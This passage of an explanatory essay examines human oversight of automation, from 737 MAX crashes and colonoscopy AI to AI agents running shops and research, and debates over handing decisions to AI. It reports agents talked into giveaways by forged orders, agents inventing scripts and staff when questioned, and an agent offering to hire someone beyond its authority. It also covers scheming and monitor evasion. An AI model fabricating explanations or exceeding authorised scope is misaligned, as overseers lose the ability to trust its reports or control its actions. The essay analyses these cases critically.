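The next crew faced several alerts at once while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says the Lion Air pilots took longer, and quotes the investigators' finding that the crew did not understand what was happening or know how to resolve it. The investigators also blamed lapses in training and poor teamwork in the cockpit, according to AVweb's *Lion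 Air*.

In the following weeks, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for this kind of failure but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilot lost control, Ethiopia's transport minister told Africanews (2022). All 157 people on board died.

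Investigators disagreed about how much the second crew could have known. Ethiopia's report named MCAS as the probable cause and criticised the lack of documentation for crews. The NTSB, the American investigator, called that criticism misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months earlier. It also argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. BEA (2023) agreed with Ethiopia about the role of MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance.

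Both sides may be partly right. A procedure that works can still be of little use if the crew has only seconds to recognise that it applies. Bainbridge had warned that people don't retain much from instruction without practice, and the pilots had received instructions without formal training. The system was therefore not comprehensible to either crew, but for different reasons. The Lion Air crew lacked basic information about it, while the Ethiopian crew probably had the information but not the practice.

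The Air France A330's autopilot disconnected when its speed readings became inconsistent, whereas MCAS on the MAX kept acting on a false reading, even though the aircraft had a second sensor that could have revealed the error. According to Flightradar24, Boeing's redesign made MCAS compare both sensors before it activates, limited it to one activation in response to a false reading, and allowed pilots to override it with the control column. These changes make safety depend less on how quickly a crew can diagnose a fault.

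### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigations explain failures in detail but provide little evidence of how often supervision works. Even if crews recovered from 99 of every 100 such failures, the most thorough reports would be about the one that ended in an accident. The Lion Air aircraft landed after similar trouble on the flight before it crashed. BEA's report includes a study of other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. To estimate how often crews cope, researchers would need to count all such events, including those that ended in a routine landing and a maintenance log entry.

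Accident reports also can't show what would have happened without automation. Pilots who flew every hour by hand would stay in practice, but they would get tired and make other mistakes. Even if automation contributed to an accident, it may have prevented others.

### Doctors before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this bias by including ordinary cases. It uses records of colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera, from four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed a program that marks possible growths on the screen. The program switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

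The researchers compared roughly three months before the program arrived with three months afterwards, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the program. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was installed | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
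| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The nineteen doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they seem unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the program was off. This would still harm patients, but attention might recover much faster than a lost skill.

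The fall may also have had a cause other than AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload could have affected the results. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which might have shown whether they were rushing. They also had no comparison group of centres that never installed AI.

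The results with AI on are another reason for caution. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, but in Poland detection with AI was slightly lower than it had been before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients could also have lowered detection after the introduction, both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so there was no sign that doctors missed more of them.

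If AI caused the decline, a trial can make the tool look better than it is, because doctors who have used it perform worse without it than they did before. In the later period, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but detection with AI was no higher than in the earlier period.

By contrast, a later Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that endoscopists' detection rates kept improving over three years, even when they weren't using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study in the journal *Endoscopy*. This is evidence against lasting deskilling, at least among those doctors.

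A different concern in the letter is that the program may have drawn doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. In the Japanese data, examinations without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. Such a shift in attention would also make the adenoma detection rate a poor measure of a doctor's performance, because a doctor could improve it by finding growths that matter little. But the study was observational, so the difference might also reflect which patients had AI-assisted examinations.

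### A threshold for high-stakes decisions

A growing number of researchers who study people and machines have concluded, some of them reluctantly, that an automated tool shouldn't make high-stakes decisions unless it is much better than people at making them. They argue that people pay less attention when a machine rarely makes mistakes. A program that is often wrong keeps its supervisor alert, so the danger is greatest when a program is reliable enough for people to trust it but still makes enough mistakes to need supervision.

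Suppose the invented hospital's staff make five serious errors in every 1,000 bed decisions, and the program makes ten. During a one-week trial, the manager catches eight of the ten, so only two reach patients and the program seems safer than the staff. A year later she catches only one of the ten, so nine reach patients, almost twice as many as when the staff made the decisions. A program that made only one serious error per 1,000 decisions would be safer than the staff even if she caught none.

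The hospital should therefore judge the program mainly by its own error rate and treat the manager's supervision only as an extra safeguard. A clearly imperfect program might still help as an adviser, even if it falls below the threshold, if it has information that people lack, because its users would know to question it. But they might stop questioning it as it improved, even before it was good enough to work alone.

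The threshold is harder to apply when a machine's performance varies with the situation. An autopilot may be much better than a tired pilot at holding a steady course for ten hours, but it can't do so without reliable speed data. Its average performance is little help in deciding who should fly after the speed probes freeze. The threshold has to apply separately to each kind of situation, and a hospital may have few examples of the rare ones.

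### Training and shared work

Designers who can't meet the threshold can try to keep people able to take over. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or practise on a simulator. The hospital could have its staff assign the beds themselves one morning a week. This would maintain their skills and show where they still disagree with the program, but the hospital would lose the program's advantages on those mornings.

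A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The Air France crew's experience shows that a recent simulator exercise may not be enough. Training also does little to keep people attentive. In experiments, experts became complacent as readily as novices, and extended practice didn't eliminate the problem.

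Another approach keeps people involved by giving them part of the work and moving tasks between them and the machine as conditions change. When a program is clearly better at one part of a job, people can concentrate on the rest. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation planned such a division for injury claims in 2018. Its program could accept straightforward claims but could not decline any, so staff had to handle every claim that might be refused. This protected claimants from wrongful automated refusals, although the program could still approve claims it shouldn't.

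Moving tasks back and forth between people and machines causes its own problems. In one of the experiments Bainbridge reviewed, overall control was better by hand when people had a single task, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. That suggests giving the machine more to do when people are busy. But another researcher observed that people let the computer take most of the responsibility when their workload was light and overrode it much more often when it was heavy. People also have to know who is in control at each moment. On Air France 447, one copilot took over the controls and the other took them back almost at once, both without saying so.

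### Designing ways to intervene

Even an alert supervisor may leave a mistake alone if correcting it means shutting down the whole system. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes that designers let users change a system's behaviour temporarily while it keeps running in the background. For example, some lorry drivers switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway entrances because merging cars trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended it briefly would avoid this.

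Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. At the simplest level, the hospital's manager might pause transfers to the fourth floor until someone repairs the lift. At higher levels, she might choose a bed for one patient herself, change a rule to see what happens, or adjust several programs that affect one another. She should be able to see when an intervention begins and ends, undo it quickly, and record her reasons. If she keeps making the same correction, the hospital should change the program permanently.

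This approach helps a supervisor only after she has noticed a problem. Automatic resumption can also be dangerous. It works for a lorry that has passed the motorway entrance, because the reason for intervening has gone. But on the 737 MAX, the sensor stayed faulty and MCAS repeatedly resumed pushing the nose down. A system should resume by itself only if it can confirm that the problem is over, or if resuming too early would do little harm.

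Herrmann derived the six levels from theory and knows of no complete system of this kind to test. Laboratory experiments are difficult because interventions respond to problems that are rare and hard to anticipate. A hospital could learn more by logging every intervention and what happened to the patients afterwards. It would also have to review a random sample of the decisions the manager left alone, because the log would not include the mistakes she missed.

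## Trials of AI agents running shops and doing research

Cooling plants and taxis each do one job, and their performance is fairly easy to measure. Since 2025, companies have also let agents based on language models run small shops, manage staff and do research, where much of the work is deciding what to do next. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built or ran the agents, but a few outsiders have checked it.

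### A shop in an office kitchen

In spring 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, stocked the shelves. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Its instructions were to make a profit and not to let its balance fall below zero.

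A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the shop's full history would have exceeded that limit. Claudius therefore kept notes on information such as its balance and expected cash flow. Its knowledge of the business depended on what it had written down and whether it later consulted those notes.

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that a customer wanted, started a pre-order service when someone suggested one, and refused to give instructions for making harmful substances. But the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. The largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which became popular after someone requested one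 as a joke. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid.

None of these mistakes came from a lack of tacit knowledge. Claudius could have looked up the cost of a cube, for example.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could read the agent's messages and notes but still doesn't know what caused the episode.

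### Talking the agent into bad deals

Anthropic's staff soon found they could get discounts by asking for them. Claudius handed out discount codes, let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away. One employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

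Other models had the same weakness. By August 2025 Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where six models had served more than 500 people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of over $14,000, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

In one office, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" and priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer then asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but agreed to $50,000 after he told it to redo the sum. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit, which left him with almost $49,000 to spend. The agent later estimated that filling all its happy-hour orders would cost about $493,000,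 against $40 of revenue. After someone asked whether the offer was sustainable, it asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders.

A customer had asked this agent to begin every message with a score for trust and another for business. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed to give far more weight to these scores than to profit. The customer had changed the controller's standards, whereas the danger in the hospital example was that the program would change the standards of the managers who rate it.

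When people can manipulate a controller, control passes to whoever does it best. If a ward manager found that the hospital's program released a bed whenever she called a case "heartbreaking", her patients would get beds ahead of patients whose managers only reported the facts. She would have real authority over some assignments, even though the program still made all of them.

Many of the customers in these offices worked in AI and enjoyed trying to fool the agents, usually several times a day at each machine. Andon Labs accepts that this makes the trials less realistic, so the losses are a poor guide to what the shop would have lost with ordinary office workers. But a controller that allocates hospital beds or insurance payments would face people with much more to gain from fooling it than a free tungsten cube.

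### New tools, fixed procedures and a second agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase of the trial, describes a more successful business with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could collect payment before placing an order, but it still had to ask a person to make purchases.

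Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic considers fixed procedures one of the most effective changes. For example, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

In the trial, Claudius also had a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and could approve or reject financial decisions. Anthropic hoped this would stop Claudius from giving money away.

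| Way of giving money away | Change after the second agent arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Free items | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credit | Doubled |

Seymour refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Seymour. The two agents sometimes messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence" until the researchers changed the agents' instructions.

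Both agents used the same model, which probably explains why Seymour was a poor check. Suppose an agent accepts 20 of every 100 bad deals it is offered, and a supervisor would also miss 20 of the 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four bad deals get past both, but if the supervisor makes the same mistakes as the agent, all 20 do. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

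Anthropic's report on Claudius can't show how much each change affected profits. Anthropic replaced the model, tools and instructions over the same months, and many customers had grown tired of asking for discounts. Nobody ran the old and new versions side by side to compare their profits, whereas Trane's buildings alternated between two controllers from day to day.

### Seizing control with a false claim

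The improved agents were still easy to mislead about who was in charge. When Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new boss, an AI agent, one employee claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The people running the trial had to give the post back to Seymour.

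In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test a machine in their newsroom. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reporters quickly manipulated the agent, Claudius, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that they got it to give away its entire stock. Adding a second agent, Seymour, didn't prevent this. Someone produced an official-looking document in which a board of directors suspended Seymour's power to approve spending and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed it on, Seymour eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

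Requiring a supervisor's approval therefore protects a business only if the supervisor can verify who is giving the orders. Banks and hospitals already verify people's identities with passwords, signatures and calls to a known number. The same methods would probably have stopped the false board, and they don't require a more intelligent model.

Claudius and Seymour also agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The agents hadn't checked whether the deal was legal, and as far as the report shows, no customer had set out to deceive them.

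### Explanations the agents made up

People who supervise an agent often ask it how it works, but it may make up the answer. An agent based on GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve, but it had no such script. When a founder of the company questioned this, the agent gave the script's name and a list of its inputs. It didn't admit the truth even after he threatened to shut it down, and only offered to stop using the script.

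Another agent, based on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, claimed that a team of specialists reviewed its prices. When asked for their names, it invented four people. Its written reasoning, unlike its answer, showed that it had no actual names before it made some up. This fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning can reveal misconduct when the agent happens to mention it there.

Andon Labs uses other language models to check the agents' messages for problems as they arrive. To save money, these models read only a short piece of text at a time, so they often can't tell whether a statement is true. A separate model later searches longer records. Neither method would help a customer who has to decide immediately whether to believe that a pricing team exists.

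### An AI manager with human staff

Andon Labs moved on to businesses with employees, which it describes as having no human decision-makers, according to Fortune (2026). In San Francisco it gave an agent called Luna a company credit card, $100,000 and a shop, Andon Market, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna, which also runs on Claude, chose the shop's stock, decoration and opening hours. It advertised for staff, held about 20 interviews and hired people. But it failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It also didn't tell applicants at first that their boss would be an AI.

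In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI store manager, had dismissed an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so the lateness continued while it issued warnings and arranged extra training. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

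The employee had apparently learned that Luna would do little when disobeyed. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" because the employee's departure would have left the shop unattended. After the dismissal, Luna recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have lacked the right experience.

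A newer model didn't make Luna stricter. In July, when Luna ran on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says a human boss would have dismissed the first employee much sooner. That seems likely, but Andon Labs had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

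Future agents may be less lenient. According to Barmann, Petersson told *Inc.* that companies increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* mentions earlier trials in which agents failed to pay refunds and misled suppliers to gain an advantage. An agent trained harder for profit might give fewer discounts and treat staff and customers worse.

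### Who runs the shop

Luna has less authority than its title suggests. Felix, a clerk quoted by Slashdot, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he was almost running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still considers it a decent manager because it is flexible when staff need time off.

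Luna controls the till, which made one purchase slower. A reporter from SFGate had to buy a drink from Luna by telephone, although Felix was standing at the counter, and Luna first misheard the brand, Olipop, as "lollipop".

Luna's staff also can't rely on what it says about the shop. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna told a journalist that the store sold tea, which it doesn't, and claimed to have signed the lease, which a person had to do. The voice system runs on a faster and cheaper model that is more easily confused, so a stronger model might make fewer of these errors.

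A café in Stockholm shows what an agent can miss when it isn't physically present. The café's manager, a Gemini-based agent called Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

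The staff could easily have described everything that Mona didn't know about the kitchen. A list of the café's equipment and a rule that a barista had to see each new kind of order before it went out might have prevented both mistakes. The same remedy helped Claudius, except that here the check would draw on what the staff know.

### What the businesses earned

Mona did well at other parts of the job. It obtained permits, hired two baristas and found unusual sources of income. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a customer who paid $952, or about $3.17 a cup, for 300 coffee vouchers to give away. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days.

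Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café had less than $5,000 of its original budget left after its sales, before expenses, had passed $5,700. Some of the spending would have gone on startup costs, as in any new café.

NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that Andon Market's balance fell from $100,000 in March 2026 to $61,186 five months later. SFGate found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI alone. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted it would make a profit within three months, though its founders thought this unlikely. The employees are on Andon Labs' payroll, so if the company doesn't charge their wages to the shop, the true loss is larger than the fall in the balance.

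A competent transfer requires the agent to do as well as people do, and these trials can't show whether the agents came close. Many shops run by people lose money in their first year, and a person told to open a boutique with no particular purpose might have done no better. A fairer test would give several human managers and several agents the same budget in similar locations. Even then, the agents would have to need less rescuing by people than they did here, or the researchers would have to account for that help in the comparison.

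Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the results, since in September 2026 it began offering its platform to people who want agents to run their companies. But it has published many embarrassing failures, and visits by reporters broadly support its account. Its most doubtful claim is that its businesses have no human decision-makers. People prompted Luna to consider the dismissal, reviewed its recommendation and carried it out.

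### Measuring who leads research

AI companies have begun to give agents part of their own research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, grades the company's AI research work by how much of it Claude does. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. The models might overstate Claude's role, for example by treating a researcher's detailed plan as a minor instruction. But a constant error of this kind can't easily explain the rise. If the models wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing.

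The rating error could still have grown over the six months. As researchers used Claude for more of their work, more borderline cases would have come up, and the raters may have decided too many of them in Claude's favour. To check, Anthropic could ask outside researchers to rate a random sample of tasks from both months without telling them which month each task came from.

Even an accurate figure for the share of tasks that Claude leads would not measure who controls the research. Suppose people choose all 100 of a laboratory's tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. Claude then has considerable authority over how the work proceeds but little over its direction. If Claude also wrote the shortlist from which people choose next month's tasks, its authority could grow a great deal while the share stayed at 26%.

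OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. That fraction excludes failed tasks. If 70 of 100 such tasks succeeded and people helped with 36 of those, the agents would have completed only 34 of the 100 alone. A laboratory might still save a lot of time if each intervention took five minutes, but not if a researcher had to follow the whole task to know when to intervene.

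### When the original researchers judged the results

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran a more independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

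The original authors were well placed to spot a weak result because they had spent months on the same question. They also had a stake in the comparison and may have favoured their own approach. Reviewers who knew neither team would be fairer, particularly if they judged both the agents' papers and the human ones without knowing which were which. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents succeed, and stronger models have appeared since.

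These results are consistent with the companies' figures, because much of a laboratory's work consists of tasks such as running an experiment that someone has already designed. An agent can lead many of those tasks without being able to turn an open question into a convincing paper. But the case studies are better evidence about whether a machine could take over the whole process, because the people who judged the work knew what a good answer required and didn't work for the company that built the agent.

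Mistakes take longer to appear in research than in shopkeeping. Claudius's loss on tungsten cubes showed up in its balance within days. A laboratory that pursued the wrong question might not find out for a year, and an agent that led more of the work could take it further in the wrong direction before then.

### Reviewing code faster than people can read it

People who keep the right to approve an agent's work may not have time to examine it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this problem in a study of 802 developers whose output was about twice the baseline. For example, a reviewer with two hours a day to read ten changes can spend 12 minutes on each, but only six if the number of changes doubles and her time doesn't.

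Studies of this kind often rely on two measures, which He and colleagues also consider. The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that reviewers accept into the shared code, and the revert rate is the share that someone later undoes. A high merge rate could mean that the code is good or that the reviewers are rushed. A low revert rate is more reassuring, but the rate counts only faults that someone has noticed, traced to a particular change and chosen to fix by undoing it, so it misses undiscovered security flaws.

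Neither rate measures whether reviewers understood what they approved. Good tests can make up for some lack of understanding, but understanding matters when the code fails in a way the tests didn't cover and someone has to repair it quickly. A company could test reviewers' understanding by asking them to predict what a change would do in an unfamiliar case. It could also add a few known faults to the changes and count how many the reviewers catch before and after the workload doubles.

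### Staying within what people have authorised

Reviewers can look only at the work an agent submits, but an agent may also do things nobody asked for. When an employee told Claudius that people were taking items without paying, it offered to hire him as its security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. Claudius withdrew the offer after a colleague pointed this out, so no harm followed. An agent that could sign contracts and make payments might have hired him before anyone noticed.

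More capable models haven't solved this problem. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A controller can therefore take over from people only if it also keeps to the decisions they have given it, even when going beyond them would help it finish the task.

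## Arguments about handing high-stakes decisions to AI

No society has handed AI its most consequential decisions, such as whether to go to war or build still more powerful AI. There are no results to observe, so the arguments for and against doing so depend on their premises. Trials of AI shop managers and research agents provide evidence about a few of those premises, but a country could not end a failed handover the way Andon Labs can close a shop that loses money.

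AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) sets out the basic worry in five steps. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions. People will therefore give them most decisions in which competence matters. The systems will also be able to take over decisions nobody gave them, because they can manipulate situations. Once AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future, which will then be bad by human standards.

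The step from making most decisions to controlling the future is doubtful. AI Impacts itself points out that people already own software far better than they are at its task and don't seem to lose power to it. For example, a driver who follows a navigation program at every turn still chooses the destination. This objection is weaker if the software also chooses destinations. People who favour a handoff reject the argument's last step, which depends on what the AI systems would do with control.

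### Trust too early, decisions too late

The forecasters who distinguish a trust handoff from a decision handoff expect powerful companies and governments to mistime both. They think these organisations will start relying on AI systems not to betray them while the risk is still high, but will keep people in charge of decisions long after those people have started mostly slowing things down. Between the two handoffs, AI systems might run their own data centres and be able to seize power if they tried, while people still refused to let them solve urgent problems.

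Competition is one reason to expect people to trust AI early. A government in an arms race may conclude that every alternative is worse than letting AI direct its military strategy, and it can't hand over those decisions without also trusting the system. Two rival governments might even want AI systems to enforce a treaty because neither believes the other would keep it. Handing over decisions also sounds frightening, and Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) warns that developers may put it off for this reason but go on training more capable models. A more capable model could do more harm, so its developers have to trust it more even if its official role stays the same.

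People could still be right to keep making decisions themselves when an AI system is trustworthy. The forecasters compare such a system to a candidate for chief executive of a charity. The board may be sure that she would never lie and would always obey, yet reject her because she would take risks it dislikes. Partly for this reason, the forecasters say they aren't confident in their prediction.

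Critics object that the term "trust handoff" is too vague for anyone to test a prediction that one will happen. Suppose someone predicts a handoff by 2028, and in 2029 AI systems run much of the economy while other AI systems monitor them. People would disagree about whether the handoff had happened. The vagueness also lets a writer defend the modest claim that these systems could do great harm if they all worked together, and then write as if a reckless handoff were inevitable.

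A company could make the idea more precise by measuring how much it relies on a model's good behaviour. For example, it could give testers the same access as the model and ask them to plant 100 faults. If its monitors missed 30, the company would know roughly how much a hostile model could get past them. Whether it had handed over trust "too early" would still depend on how much good the model was doing and how likely it was to turn hostile.

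### Conditions for deferring to AI about AI

A post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, discusses when people should let AI systems manage the dangers of AI itself. The systems would do nearly all the work of developing and aligning their successors, deal with outside threats such as rival projects, and make the strategic decisions. The post is mainly about developers who have to hand over this work in a hurry. Redwood Research considers this very risky and would much prefer that developers had more time.

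To be handed high-stakes decisions, the AI systems must not be scheming, that is, pretending to share their developers' aims while working towards others. They must also be aligned and competent at work that people can't check, such as deciding on an overall strategy. Finally, they must make each generation of successors better aligned and wiser, so that the first generation needn't be perfect.

The post mostly assumes that somebody has dealt with scheming separately. That is a large assumption, since Redwood Research considers ruling out scheming to be most of the difficulty in becoming, say, 95% confident in a handoff. The post's other proposals also depend on it, because they rely on behavioural tests, and a scheming system would behave well whenever it suspected a test.

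If the systems aren't scheming, developers could test them on research questions with known but unpublished answers, much as Kirgis and colleagues did. They could also deliberately supervise one system badly during training and then examine it more carefully. If it proves much worse than it had seemed, a system trained under the best available supervision may also have faults that nobody can see. But checking a project that would take people several years may also take people years. Redwood Research expects such tests to help developers improve their systems but not to provide strong assurance.

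The hope that AI systems will improve their successors depends on a feedback loop. If each generation has 20% fewer serious flaws than the one before, about 11% of the original number remain after ten generations. If each has 20% more, there are about six times as many as at the start. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points that lead to improvement the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but doesn't know how good the first systems must be to start inside it.

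The post puts the chance of success above 90% if the first systems are good enough and have a lead of about a month over outside threats. This estimate is a judgement and isn't based on measurements. If success required ten generations in a row to go well, and their failures were independent, each generation would need about a 99% chance of going well for the overall chance to reach 90%.

Whether to hand over control also depends on the alternatives. Redwood Research says that with very little time left, it could make sense to defer even to systems that are probably scheming. This is right if every other option is worse, but the argument is easy to abuse. Two companies could each hand over control too soon because each expects the other to do so. A company might also defer to its AI systems on everything except their advice to slow down, which would defeat much of the purpose of deferring.

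### Handing over moral decisions

Redwood Research wants the AI systems to keep taking orders from some group of people and to leave long-term questions of value to humans. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing over most of those questions too. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs under that name, expects AI systems to become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with rapid change. He also points out that almost every past society committed moral wrongs it failed to recognise, so ours probably does too. He would therefore give control to systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result.

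He sets six tests for AI systems to pass before people hand over most critical decisions.

| Test | What people should look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence, from behaviour or from inspecting the system's motives, that it isn't scheming |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and more skill at philosophy than the best humans |
| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to new evidence |
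| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough for the decisions at hand, and immense superiority before it makes most decisions |
| Tested | Success with less important decisions, such as running a company, and then a period of advising on important ones |

The agents in the shop trials would have failed several of these tests. Claudius abolished its discounts and brought them back within days, and Luna forgot its own attendance policy. The intelligence test conflicts with Redwood Research's advice, which is to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires because weaker systems are less likely to scheme. A vastly more intelligent system might make better decisions, but the alignment test would be harder to apply to it.

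Philosophical aptitude may be the hardest to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, and he wants it to hold some moral views that people don't. But philosophers disagree about most of the questions that matter here. The AI can show that it is better than they are only where it disagrees with them, and they can't easily confirm that it is right in those cases.

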